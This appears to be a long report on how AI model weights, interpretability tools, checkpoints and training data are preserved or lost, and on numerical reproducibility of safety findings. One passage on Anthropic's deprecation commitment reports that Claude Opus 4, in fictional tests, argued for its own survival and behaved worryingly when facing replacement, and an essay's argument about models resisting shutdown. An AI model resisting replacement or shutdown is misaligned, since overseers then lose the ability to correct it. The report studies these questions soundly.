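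Some providers close a model to new users before retiring it. Google's cloud platform, for example, blocks new access one month before the retirement date. Customers whose products depend on the model keep their access, but independent checkers have often never used it before, so it may become unavailable to them well before its official retirement date.

xAI gave nine days' notice in May 2026, by the developer's account cited above. The company announced another redirect in September, for an image model, in xAI's *Release Notes*. But Grok 4 stayed available through Oracle, a cloud provider, until August 15, three months after xAI had retired it, as Oracle's *xAI Grok 4 (Deprecated)* records. Researchers who miss a deadline should therefore look at other platforms before giving up.

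Llama users depend much less on Meta's plans, since anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them and run a retired model on suitable hardware. People who rent access to Llama can still lose a version when the hosting company removes it, as with other hosted models. DigitalOcean, one such company, typically supports the two or three most recent versions and gives 14 days' notice before removing one, according to its *Model Support Policy*.

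### When a company releases the old weights

Of the companies that run their main models as closed services, xAI has gone furthest in later releasing those models' weights. It published Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2 in August 2025, and the two releases allow different checks.

The released Grok-1 model is a base model that was not fine-tuned for a particular task such as conversation. Fine-tuning changes how a model responds, so a safety finding about the chat product couldn't be checked properly on the released model. Willison (2024), in *Grok-1 code and model weights release*, gave the download size as 318 GB and estimated that running the model would take about 320 GB of graphics memory.

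xAI has released the final weights of Grok 2 but not the base weights or the training code, and it has not disclosed the training data, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *Grok 2* entry. Outsiders can fit probes to the final model and repeat tests on it, but they can't establish what fine-tuning changed without the base weights.

Musk also promised to release Grok 3's weights. In *Elon Musk’s xAI joins open-source AI race against China*, Jiang reported in August 2025 that they would be released within six months. In February 2026, when they were due, Musk answered "Yes" to a question about releasing them, according to TechBriefly's *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open-source Grok 3 model* (2026). xAI retired Grok 3 from its service that May. By mid-2026, users were complaining that the weights had still not been released, according to *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline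 for open-sourcing Grok 3*. That source is a summary of a Reddit discussion and so is weak evidence, but if it is right, outsiders could by then neither use Grok 3 through xAI's service nor download it.

OpenAI has also released open weights, most notably in August 2025, but those were for new models and don't help anyone check a finding about a retired one.

### Anthropic's commitment

On November 4, 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its old models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* covers every model it has publicly released and every model "deployed for significant internal use moving forward". Including internal models is valuable because outsiders may know little about a model that only employees use. Anthropic doesn't define "significant", but a checkpoint that a research team examined once and put aside probably wouldn't qualify.

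In its November announcement, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights for at least as long as the company exists. Two months later, it revised the promise in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the document that describes the character and values it wants its models to have. Anthropic added that it will try to find a way to preserve the weights even if the company ceases to exist, but it also added an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal requirement to delete them.

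Anthropic lists four downsides to retiring models. The first is a safety risk, because some Claude models have taken misaligned actions in tests when they faced replacement. In fictional scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its own survival when it learned that it would be taken offline, especially if its successor didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but behaved in worrying ways when the scenario left it none. Anthropic hopes that making retirement less final will give models less reason to do this. The other downsides are that users lose models they value, that researchers can no longer compare old models with new ones, and, most speculatively, that the models themselves might have interests that matter morally.

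Only the point about research has much to do with checking safety findings, and Anthropic treats it briefly. It doesn't mention keeping intermediate checkpoints, activations or interpretability tools, or giving outsiders access to the weights. Repeating the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would take more than the final weights, which are the only part the commitment clearly covers. Anthropic may well have kept the rest, though it hasn't promised to.

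Anthropic also promised to interview each model it deprecates about its development, use and deployment, and about any preferences it has concerning future models. It will store the transcripts with its own analysis. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement, but asked Anthropic to standardise the interviews and to give more support to users attached to a particular model. Anthropic acted on both requests. The interviews have limited value as evidence about safety because they record what a model writes in one unusual setting. Anthropic concedes in *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* that the context, and the model's trust in the company, can bias the answers.

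Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process. Anthropic released it in March 2024 and retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it available to all paying users of its chat service. Developers can apply to use it through the API, which lets their own software send requests to the model, and Anthropic intends to approve applications liberally. Anthropic also gave Opus 3 a newsletter in response to its request for somewhere to publish its reflections. Staff review the essays before posting them but don't edit them.

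Outsiders can use the API to rerun old prompts on Opus 3 and see whether it still responds as published. The API doesn't give them access to the model's activations, so it doesn't help them check findings about its internals.

Anthropic chose to keep Opus 3 available after retirement because researchers found it interesting and many users loved its character. It hasn't committed to doing the same for other models, since the cost of serving old models rises roughly in proportion to how many there are, but it hopes to make past models available to the public again at some point.

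### Whether keeping the weights is enough

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, Mowshowitz called Anthropic's commitment to preserve model weights an excellent first step that went beyond anything seen at other AI labs, but argued that much remained to be done, above all on access. This criticism is clearly right when it comes to checking findings, because outsiders who cannot use the stored weights can only read the record, just as if the company had deleted the weights.

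Some people responded to the announcement by telling Anthropic to publish the old weights. Mowshowitz considers this unreasonable, because the weights would reveal trade secrets, and suggests continued access through a service instead. That also costs money, because engineers have to keep every old model compatible with changing systems. The company must also either keep hardware ready for infrequent requests or restart the model each time, which is slow and expensive. Mowshowitz doesn't know how much this would cost, but thinks Anthropic should keep its major models available even if access has to be slower, less reliable and more expensive. Such access would still be adequate for most safety checks, since a researcher repeating an old experiment can usually wait a day for the results.

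Mowshowitz also objects to tying the promise to Anthropic's lifetime. If the company failed, its models could disappear with it, so it could arrange now for somebody else to take over the weights. Anthropic says in *Claude's Constitution* that it will try to solve this problem, but does not name a successor. In an essay on the forum LessWrong about the disappearance of hosted models, Vale fears that the modern history of AI is already being lost. One reader proposed a charitable foundation as custodian. The same reader pointed out that many theoretical arguments for expecting misalignment predict how models will differ from one another, and that testing those predictions requires the older models.

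Another criticism is that preservation does less good than it seems. Meditations on Digital Minds' *Model weight preservation* considers whether it helps the models themselves, if they have interests at all. It is unclear who would benefit. The being with interests might be a particular piece of hardware running the model, or a single conversation, which often passes between several machines. Saving one copy of the weights keeps neither going. The essay compares preservation to storing a person's DNA and later using it to create happy people with the same genes. The original person would not survive as any of them, and their happiness would not make up for harm the original person had suffered.

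An obvious objection to the comparison is that weights encode most of a model's psychology, while DNA doesn't encode a person's. The essay argues that even a perfect double in a distant galaxy, with the same genes and the same psychology, wouldn't let you survive your own death. If this is right, it also weakens Anthropic's safety reason, because a model that reasoned the same way would not be reassured by the promise and would have as much motive to resist shutdown as before.

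I find no comparable weakness in the research reason.

 

Someone checking a finding needs the same numbers, but doesn't need the original hardware or any particular conversation to have survived. The essay still supports preservation, mainly as a precedent for cooperating with AI systems and avoiding irreversible acts.

In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom argues that Anthropic should not have promised to preserve model weights. Tests before release can miss dangerous abilities, and users have often discovered new abilities months later. If a deployed model turned out to be extremely good at designing biological weapons, keeping its weights could be reckless, because someone might steal them or the model might copy itself out of the company's systems. Haggstrom also rejects preserving weights to keep models from misbehaving, because a company should never deploy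 a model it has to placate.

The exception for extreme cases might cover this situation, although Anthropic's only example is a legal order. But a model that passed its safety tests and then proved dangerous is the one investigators would most want to examine, because its internals could show why the tests failed. As a compromise, one of Haggstrom's readers suggested keeping such a model offline in a secure facility, letting safety researchers study it there, and deleting it on a fixed date.

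Anthropic calls the commitment a small, low-cost step that avoids irreversibly closing off options. The cost of storage does seem trivial. *Model weight preservation* gives a figure of under $100 a year for one copy of Sonnet 4.5. That figure came from asking three chatbots, but the cost would still be trivial if it were a hundred times higher. The software developer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, dismisses the welfare argument as science fiction but is still completely in favour of archiving weights.

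A good reason to keep retired models is that a closed model could be reopened if computing became cheaper, a new law required it or policy changed, while a deleted model could not. For now, though, Anthropic alone decides whether to reopen a model and for whom, and outsiders have to take its word that the files still exist. It kept Opus 3 available largely because people were fond of it, but a disputed safety finding may well concern a model that has no such following.

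## Hosted tools and downloadable files: what has lasted

Rechecking a finding about a model's internals requires both the model's weights and the tools that read those internals. Researchers have shared these tools as hosted services, which run on the owner's servers and are used through a website or an API, and as downloadable files. A file may contain the same SAE or activations as a hosted tool, but users have to run it on their own machines.

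When the owner stops running a hosted tool, everyone loses it at once. The owner may have run out of money, changed its business or lost interest, even if the research is still relevant. A file survives as long as anyone keeps a copy, but files are harder to use. The weights of Llama 3.3 70B take up about 140 GB at two bytes per number, so most people who download an SAE for it can't run the model on a computer they own. Files can also go wrong without anyone noticing, as happened to one widely studied set of checkpoints.

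### Goodfire's tools for Llama 3.3 70B

Goodfire released the same SAE as a hosted tool and as a downloadable file. On December 23, 2024, it launched Ember, a hosted service that ran Llama and let users look up features, see when they were active and turn them up or down. Its early users included Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception. On January 10, 2025, the company released the SAE for download, along with one for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. The second release turned out to be important because SAEs trained with different seeds learn partly different features, so nobody could have recreated this one by training another.

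In February 2026, Goodfire added a notice to *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B*, its original report on the SAE. According to the notice, the demo interface and API "have been deprecated". It gives no closing date, and "deprecated" can mean either that a service has closed or that it soon will. In both cases, the demo and API are too unreliable for new research to depend on.

Most of what Goodfire reported about individual features can still be checked with the file. In one demonstration, the company asked Llama about the Andromeda galaxy while turning up a feature that made it talk like a pirate. Anthropic's Claude scored each response from 0 to 100 for coherence and pirate style. At a strength of 0.4 the response had traces of pirate speech, and at about 0.5 the style changed completely. At 0.6 most of the facts were still right, apart from the galaxy's size. At 1 many were wrong,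 and Llama gave measurements in nautical units such as knots. At 1.4 every factual claim was wrong, but the score was still high, presumably because Goodfire hadn't asked Claude to check the facts.

To repeat this, a researcher would run Llama, add the feature's decoder vector to the activations at layer 50, and read the answers. They would need the feature's number and would have to work out what a strength of 1 meant, because Ember's software set that scale. Other claims depended more on the service.

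| Goodfire's claim | Can outsiders still check it? |
|---|---|
| A particular feature is active on a particular text | Yes, with Llama's weights and the SAE file |
| Turning up one feature makes Llama talk like a pirate | Yes, though matching the published strengths may take some trial and error |
| Three features of Llama 3.1 8B predict financial sentiment with 75% accuracy | Partly; the announcement identifies the features only by their labels |
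| Turning up a refusal feature when a jailbreak is detected adds no delay or cost | The effect on refusals, yes; the delay and cost on Ember's servers, no |
| Ember's Auto Steer finds suitable features from a short description | No, unless Goodfire releases the software |
| The features Goodfire removed were harmful or inactive | Only if Goodfire grants access to them |

Goodfire also published example notebooks that anyone can keep. But they were written for Ember, so once the service shuts down, someone has to rewrite them to use the SAE directly. The company's tests of steering quality have a similar weakness because they relied on scores from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic retired in October 2025.

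The removed features are a more serious gap for safety research. Goodfire removed about 3.5% of the features from the SAE for Llama 3.3 70B and about 30% from the one for Llama 3.1 8B. Both figures include dead features, which are never active, so they don't show how many features the company considered harmful. It said most of the harmful ones concerned graphic descriptions of crimes, which the SAE had learned from a public collection of a million chatbot conversations. Goodfire's *Our approach to safety* also lists features for "malicious behaviors" among those removed, and these may be what a safety researcher is looking for. If a study of the public file finds no feature for some kind of malicious behaviour, the SAE may never have learned one, or Goodfire may have removed it. Safety researchers can email the company to ask for the missing features, but this works only as long as someone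 there answers and agrees to share them.

There also doesn't seem to be a complete public copy of the original feature labels. Users viewed them in Ember, and neither the release announcement nor the SAE's download page mentions a file of labels. Goodfire may well have kept them, and some survive in papers that quoted them.

Neuronpedia, a free platform for exploring model internals, has replaced much of what Ember did. It added the Goodfire SAE in November 2025, according to Neuronpedia's *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*. At first users could only browse features and see which ones were active on their own prompts. Neuronpedia added steering on November 22, and then the remaining API functions. It describes its feature labels as automatically generated and doesn't mention reusing Goodfire's, so they are probably new, and a reader who knows a feature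 only by its old label may have to find it again by experiment. One request can contain up to four prompts of 256 tokens each, which is enough for short test sentences but not for a long agent transcript.

The SAE file itself is safe only if enough people have copies. In April 2025, Goodfire's download page on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, showed five downloads in the previous month. The counter can miss some downloads, and others will have copied the file before and since, but there may be few independent copies.

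### Microscope and its successors

OpenAI launched Microscope in April 2020 as a website with pictures of what activates each neuron in eight or nine vision models (the announcement gives both numbers). VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches Microscope to visualize the neurons in popular machine learning models* (2020) quotes the site's aim of "providing persistent, shared artifacts to facilitate long-term comparative study". Every neuron had its own link, so readers could quickly check a researcher's claims about it. OpenAI's example was a claim that neuron 447 in layer 4c of InceptionV1, an image classifier, detects cars by combining a wheel detector and a window detector from the previous layer. A reader could open the links to all three neurons and judge whether the pictures fitted the claim. The links also identified which of the five versions of InceptionV1 the claim was about.

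OpenAI's announcement was still online in August 2026, but it could easily outlast the viewer. If the viewer did close, the loss would be limited. The models and the software that draws the pictures are public, and OpenAI released the images under a licence that allows reuse. Recomputing everything would take hundreds of GPU hours, which is well within a university's means. An independent viewer for InceptionV1, *conv2d0 · Channel 0*, already pairs each neuron with a synthetic image and the ten photographs that activate it most, and its dataset is on Hugging Face. Anyone using it to check the claim about cars would first need to confirm that it has the same version of InceptionV1.

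OpenAI's later viewers would be harder to replace. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) used GPT-4 to write an explanation for every neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older model with public weights. Its web page was still online in June 2026. OpenAI also released the explanations and activations as data, so people could rebuild the viewer if it closed. But if the data disappeared, they couldn't regenerate the same explanations, because the GPT-4 of early 2023 is no longer available.

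In 2024 OpenAI published a viewer for an SAE with 16 million features that it had trained on GPT-4. According to a message Willison noticed in the viewer, only 65,536 features were available, about 0.4% of the total, and the example texts came from a public dataset instead of OpenAI's internal training data. OpenAI hasn't released GPT-4's weights or this SAE. If the viewer goes offline and nobody has saved its contents, outsiders won't be able to rebuild it. Even while it works, they can't test features on their own texts.

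A viewer can also stay online and gradually become less useful. Neuroscope, a site by the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, shows the texts that most strongly activate each neuron in a range of models. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) notes that the site hasn't kept up with newer models. In those models, a neuron's output depends on two numbers multiplied together, called "gate" and "in". Each can be positive or negative, and a neuron can behave quite differently in each of the four combinations.

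Gerstner and Schütze studied one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, a fully open model, whose output makes the word "again" more likely. The neuron's strongest positive activations overall followed no obvious pattern. A pattern appeared only when the two numbers multiplied to give its activation were both negative, which happened 17% of the time. In those cases the neuron was often active just before "again", for example on "once" in "once again". A viewer that saved only the strongest activations overall would have missed this. Any activation dump that keeps only a selection has the same problem, because whoever made it had to guess what later researchers would want to know.

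The files released with their own tool make it fairly easy to extend. The website has pages for only a few neurons, but the dataset has statistics and the top 16 examples in each category for every neuron in the model. Anyone can use it to make a page for another neuron without running OLMo again. The code and the 45,734 texts are also public, so a researcher can run the model to collect anything the dataset omits.

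### Neuronpedia's code and data

Neuronpedia's founder, Johnny Lin, built it in 2023 as a guide to the neurons in a small version of GPT-2, using data from OpenAI and Neuroscope. Both datasets could have remained available only in their original viewers if their makers hadn't let others reuse them.

*Neuronpedia is Now Open Source* (Lin, March 2025) announced the release of Neuronpedia's code and more than 4 TB of data, covering 11 models and including over 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Neuronpedia is now both a hosted tool and a set of files, because people can run their own copy of the site and load the data into it. If the public site closed, users would lose its free computing but could keep the results, provided someone had copied the 4 TB and whatever was added later. Lin warned that the biggest risk was that other people would find the code too poorly documented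 or organised to use.

The platform was still growing in April 2026, when Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) announced a viewer for a small OpenAI model trained on Python code in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. They warned researchers to use it carefully because nobody had fully validated it. They also described a community project in which a coding agent repeats interpretability experiments on other models. Its first draft used six open models to repeat an Anthropic study of emotion concepts. Tests on other models can't confirm what Anthropic found in its own.

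The contents of an active service can also change. In November 2025, Neuronpedia replaced many of its labels for Google's Gemma 2 models with labels from a newer system. The new labels are probably better, but a reader who follows a link from an older paper may find a different description of the same feature and can't tell whether the paper's author misread it. Neuronpedia lets users download its labels, so authors can avoid this problem by saving the ones they used, along with the date.

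### What Pythia and OLMo preserve

Some developers publish much more than the final weights. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the Pythia family of language models for studying how models change during training. For each model, it released 154 checkpoints, the training code, and the training data in the order it was used. The Allen Institute for AI releases similar material for its OLMo models, including the one in the example above. Gerstner and Schütze chose that model because its training data is public, which is rare even among models with open weights.

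Researchers often assume that if a probe can read something from a model's activations, pushing the activations in the probe's direction will change what the model does. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested when in training this becomes true, which required intermediate checkpoints. Xun used six Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, took eight checkpoints of each, from step 1,000 to the last step, 143,000, and gave them four kinds of short-answer task. At each checkpoint, Xun fitted a probe, added its direction to the activations, and measured how much the model's preference for the right answer changed. Xun used random directions of the same size as a control.

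The probes were already almost perfect at step 1,000, with an AUROC of at least 0.99 in every model. The models' own answers took much longer to improve. For the largest model, the AUROC of its answer scores was 0.524 at step 1,000 and reached 0.909 only at the end. Steering with the probe's direction had no more effect than steering with a random one in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint. It made the answers worse in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and improved them in one, the largest model at step 8,000.

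That one success is weak evidence, since about two of 48 results would cross Xun's threshold by chance. The null results are also limited. In the two largest models, by Xun's estimate, an effect would have had to be about twice the largest found anywhere in the study to stand out from the noise, so small effects could have gone unnoticed. The tasks were narrow, and a property that a probe can read after less than 1% of training may be a fairly superficial feature of the text. A repeat on two OLMo 2 models showed a weaker version of the same pattern. The results seem to show that a probe that reads a property well isn't necessarily a good way to control it, at least for simple tasks and this simple steering method. With only the final weights, Xun could have shown that steering failed, but not that the probes had worked tens of thousands of training steps before the models' own answers caught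 up.

### Checkpoints with the wrong contents

Before running any experiments, Xun hashed every checkpoint and required all the hashes for a model to differ. Xun found that in one public version of Pythia-2.8B, files labelled as different training steps had identical contents. The files had plausible sizes and loaded without errors, so a researcher who didn't compare hashes might have concluded that the model barely changed during training. Xun switched to an intact version.

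Li (2026), in *Learning (to reproduce Pythia 2.8b) pretraining*, independently traced the problem through five generations of files on Hugging Face. Each generation has a standard version, trained on the Pile dataset, and a "deduped" version, trained on the Pile with repeated documents removed.

| Generation | Standard version | Deduped version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, which are identical | No problem found | No problem found |
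| 3 | Every checkpoint is a copy of the final one from generations 1 and 2 | Same problem |
| 4 | Every checkpoint is the same, and almost identical to the final deduped model | No problem found |
| 5, named simply pythia-2.8b | Some file formats have the problem of generation 4; another contains the deduped model's checkpoints | No problem found |

In the fifth generation, two people who asked for the standard model at step 1,000 could get different weights, both wrong, depending on which file format their software preferred. One would get something very close to a finished model, and the other would get the deduped model at step 1,000.

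Li also had reason to suspect that EleutherAI had trained the "deduped" 2.8B model on the wrong data. To test this, Li restarted training from the model's first checkpoint, once with each dataset, and measured which run ended closer to the published weights. The run on the standard Pile ended closer in every setup. In the best setup its distance was 2.36, compared with 2.63 for the deduped Pile. As a control, Li repeated the test on a much smaller Pythia model that nobody suspected, and the run on the deduped data ended closer, as expected.

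None of the runs reproduced the published weights exactly. EleutherAI had used 64 GPUs and Li had at most 16, and the number of GPUs changes the order in which the computer adds and rounds numbers. Li therefore calls the result convincing but not conclusive. If the result is right, any study that compared the two 2.8B models to measure the effect of removing duplicates in fact compared two models trained on the same data.

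EleutherAI was repairing the corrupt files when Li wrote, so the same name will refer to different weights before and after the repair. Someone trying to explain a strange result from an older paper will need to know which files its authors downloaded. A hash would identify them, as would the revision number that Hugging Face gives each version of a repository.

Older versions can be valuable even when a better one exists. According to EleutherAI's *Pythia-6.9B*, EleutherAI retrained the whole Pythia family to correct some inconsistent settings and renamed the models in January 2023, but kept the originals online. The retrained models did no better or worse on standard tests, but Li later used the originals as a further check. The suspect model was closer to the old standard version than to the old deduped one at every step compared.

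Even 154 checkpoints may be too few. Dahiya and Blondin wanted to study an effect in early training that fell between Pythia's checkpoints, which are 1,000 steps apart for most of the run. They had to retrain a 160-million-parameter Pythia model, saving it every 50 steps between steps 100 and 3,000 (*pythia-160m-seed42-dense*, 2026). The retrained model's error on new text differed from the original's by 0.287 at step 1,000 and by at most 0.056 from step 2,000 onward. The new run can show what tends to happen in early training, but it differed most from the original in the period the extra checkpoints were meant to cover.

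### When the training data changes

Li's test was possible only because both versions of the Pile were still obtainable. Training data matters for safety findings too. If a model seems to recognise a safety test, for instance, an investigator would want to search its training data for descriptions of that test. But datasets are more likely than weights to contain material that someone has a right to have removed.

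In 2020, EleutherAI published the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. One of them, Books3, contained about 197,000 books from a pirate library and supplied roughly 12% of the text. In August 2023, the site that hosted Books3 took it down after a complaint from the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group. Hugging Face's copy also became unavailable. People who had already downloaded the Pile still have it, and Li could train on processed versions in early 2026. But a newcomer can't count on finding a complete and lawful copy.

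A version of the Pile called Pile Uncopyrighted leaves out Books3 and four other sources. OpenAI used it for the example texts in its GPT-4 viewer. It works well for many purposes, but a researcher who uses it in place of the original is running a slightly different experiment. For example, a feature that responds to dialogue in novels might seem almost inactive because most of the novels are gone.

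In 2022 the German non-profit LAION published LAION-5B, a dataset used to train image generators, as a list of 5.85 billion web links to captioned images. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the list included links to more than a thousand confirmed images of child sexual abuse, and LAION withdrew the whole dataset. In August 2024 it published a cleaned successor, Re-LAION-5B, after removing 2,236 links with the help of child-protection organisations.

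Reproducibility does not justify keeping a public copy of the original. The successor, with about 5.5 billion entries, is a reasonable substitute for most research, although the two lists differ by far more than the 2,236 links. Both contain only the addresses of images on other people's websites. As those sites close or replace their pictures, researchers who download the same dataset a year apart will get different images. A record of which entries LAION removed, and hashes of the images a developer used, would at least let a later investigator see how far the copies differ. Such records can stay public even when the material must be withheld, and they would still be useful if a court ordered a developer to delete the data.

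### Who keeps public copies

Much of this material now depends on Hugging Face, where a repository's owner can normally delete it or make it private at any time. Published measurements of how often this happens are hard to find. To measure it, someone would need to take a dated list of every model on the site, look for each one again later, and separate deleted models from those that had been renamed or restricted to approved users. Without such a count, it is impossible to say what share of the models behind published safety findings is already gone.

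Owners can make their files on Hugging Face harder to remove by giving them a DOI, the kind of permanent identifier that journals give to articles. Dahiya and Blondin did this for their checkpoints. Hugging Face then requires the owner to ask the company before deleting, renaming or hiding the repository. This protects the files if the owner changes their mind, but not if Hugging Face itself fails.

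The Internet Archive covers only part of an evidence package. Its Wayback Machine saves copies of web pages, so it can preserve a paper, a model's description, a deprecation notice, or a page with one feature's label. It can't preserve a service like Ember, because a saved page doesn't include the server that ran Llama. People can upload weights and datasets to the Internet Archive, but it doesn't systematically collect them.

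Software Heritage, a non-profit archive started by the French research institute Inria, collects public source code along with its change history. It would be a good place to find the script that set a probe's threshold, including any errors later removed from it. But it skips very large files, so it is unsuitable for weights or activation dumps. Hugging Face stores large files separately from a repository's history, which contains only a short text file for each one, giving its size and SHA-256 hash. An archive that copied only the history would have the hashes but not the weights.

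## Whether a stored model still gives the same results

An archive can keep a model's weights for ten years and still be unable to reproduce a finding. A failing disk may have corrupted the file, or the file may be a different version from the one the researchers tested. Even an intact copy of the right version may produce different numbers on a new computer. The archive needs a separate check for each of these problems.

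### Whether the file has changed

A cryptographic hash is a short string that a program computes from all the data in a file. SHA-256, a common method, gives 64 characters however large the file is. The hash of the text "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello", which differs by a single bit, begins with 185f8db3. No published method can produce two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so matching hashes are very strong evidence that two files are identical. An archive can also record a second kind of hash in case someone finds such a method.

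For fixity checks, the custodian computes a file's hash when it arrives, recomputes it every year or so, and compares the two. The comparison can detect damage but not repair it, so the custodian also needs another copy of the file. The custodian should store the hashes separately, because anyone able to replace a file could also replace a hash stored beside it. These checks don't prove to outsiders that the custodian still holds the file.

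Saving a model's weights in another format changes the file's hash, even if the weights themselves stay the same. An archive should therefore keep the original file and record a new hash for each converted copy.

### Whether the finding used this file

A matching hash shows only that the file is the same as when someone recorded the hash. Readers can connect the file to a finding only if the researchers identified the one they used. Researchers can do this by pinning a revision, which means giving the identifier of one exact version. For example, Schwarz lists one model as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, revision 5ede1c97bbab, and gives the full identifier in the released materials. Anyone who requests that revision from Hugging Face should get the same files, even if the owner has since uploaded newer ones.

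A converted or compressed model also needs a record of what it was made from and how, because its results can differ from the original's. Schwarz's main experiments on Qwen 2.5 32B used 16-bit weights, but Schwarz also tested a copy compressed to about four bits per weight. In one test, a probe had to rank harmful requests above harmless ones on the same topic. Inserting spaces between the letters of the requests lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.824 to 0.732 for the 16-bit model and from 0.828 to 0.751 for the compressed one.

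Schwarz had hashes that identified the compressed files used in the experiment, but could not verify that they were made from the same revision of the weights. The two versions also ran on different software. Schwarz therefore attributes none of the differences to compression alone. The results were close, so the gap in the record did little harm here. If they had been far apart, nobody could have said whether the cause was the compression, the software or different weights. A note of the source revision, made at the time of the conversion, would have shown whether the weights differed.

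The record should also include the settings of each run. *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026), a study of how much models' answers vary, reports that the saved configurations from its own older experiments did not give the number formats for every run. In three sets of runs, the number of examples processed at once also varied between 1 and 32, so the researchers could not attribute the differences to the factor they had meant to test.

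People forget to record such details, so it helps to automate the record-keeping. *Model registry, versioning, traceability and reproducibility* (2025) describes a plan at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, for a central service that would trace each published model to its training run and settings. The service is meant for collections of 1,000 to more than 10,000 models. The project had about a third of one person's time, and its team was asking for as much again.

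### Why the same weights can give different numbers

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, then adds 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

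Real computers keep more digits, but the order of addition can still change the result. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders. The exact sum is zero, but the program gets 102 different answers, all extremely close to zero.

A language model adds up thousands of products to compute each activation. A GPU splits these long sums into parts, adds up each part, and combines the results. Several things can change the order of addition or the rounding:

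- **Batch size.** This is the number of requests the GPU processes together. The fastest way to split a sum depends on it, so the software may choose a different split for a different batch. On a public service the batch size depends on how many other people are using the model.
- **Number format.** The float32 format keeps about seven significant digits, float16 about three, and bfloat16 between two and three. Bfloat16 gives up digits so that it can represent much larger numbers than float16.
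- **Hardware.** Different GPUs split sums differently. The specialised circuits that multiply matrices also round in ways that the manufacturer, NVIDIA, has not officially documented and that vary between generations.
- **Software.** *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) notes that a new driver or library version can change the arithmetic even if the researcher does nothing else differently.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) measured how hardware affects results by running seven matrix multiplications on three NVIDIA GPUs. With the standard library, none of the seven gave identical results on all three. Where two GPUs gave different results, 88–99% of the output numbers differed, but by at most about five parts in a million. These runs used float32, and bfloat16 rounds far more coarsely.

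Such small differences pass through the remaining layers and affect the scores for the next token. At temperature 0, a model always picks the token with the highest score. If two tokens are almost tied, rounding can determine which one it picks, and the text that follows can then differ too. Thinking Machines Lab sent a large Qwen model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

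Test scores can change as well. Cooper and colleagues cite a study by Yuan and colleagues in which accuracy on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9% across 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. Recording the random seed doesn't prevent this. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a seed controls the random choice of tokens but not the arithmetic that produces each token's score.

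Some differences in output that look like rounding effects are caused by a change in the prompt. The standard chat format for Llama 3.2 inserts a date into the prompt. When Cooper and colleagues ran tests over two calendar days, the change of date caused up to 37.6% of the prompts to give different outputs on different GPUs, when otherwise none would have. They fixed the date for their reported experiments. An archive should store the exact sequence of tokens the model received, since the user's message and the name of the chat format may not be enough to recreate it.

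### Probes under numerical variation

Numerical variation matters for safety findings if it changes what a probe detects. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Khatri ran each model on film reviews, text messages and TruthfulQA questions, in batches of 4, 8 and 16 and in all three number formats. Khatri saved activations at four depths and four positions: the last token of the prompt and the 5th, 10th and 20th tokens of the response.

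Khatri trained 768 probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones and spam from ordinary messages. Some were logistic regressions and others were small neural networks. Khatri trained each probe on one configuration, always with a batch size of 4, and then tested it on the others. Khatri also ran the same probe on activations from two runs and counted how many individual classifications changed.

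| What changed between runs | Typical change in prompt activations | Responses with a different 20th token | Verdicts changed at the prompt | Verdicts changed at the 20th token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in float32 | At most 0.00005% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, in float16 | 0.13–0.17% | 3.6% | 0.018% | 0.63% |
| Batch size, in bfloat16 | 0.49–1.3% | 25.1% | 0.143% | 3.63% |
| Float32 to float16 | 0.11–0.16% | 4.7% | 0.012% | 0.72% |
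| Float32 to bfloat16 | 0.44–1.0% | 31.7% | 0.117% | 4.37% |

The second column gives the median distance between the two lists of activations as a percentage of the first list's geometric length, and the ranges cover the different models. The float16 rows leave out Gemma because its activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number float16 can hold, and 80% of the saved data was unusable. In the last two rows, the Llama and Qwen comparisons also involve a change of GPU, because those models' float32 weights didn't fit on the GPU Khatri used for most runs.

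In bfloat16, changing only the batch size moved Gemma's activations slightly more than switching from float32 to bfloat16 did. A researcher who records the number format but not the batch size therefore omits a setting that matters about as much. The changes had no consistent direction and grew little from layer to layer.

Across all comparisons, 0.076% of probe verdicts changed at the prompt and 2.76% changed at the 20th token. Most of the changes at the 20th token happened because rounding had led the two runs to produce different text. Where the text had diverged, 12.9% of verdicts changed, compared with 0.15% where the tokens matched.

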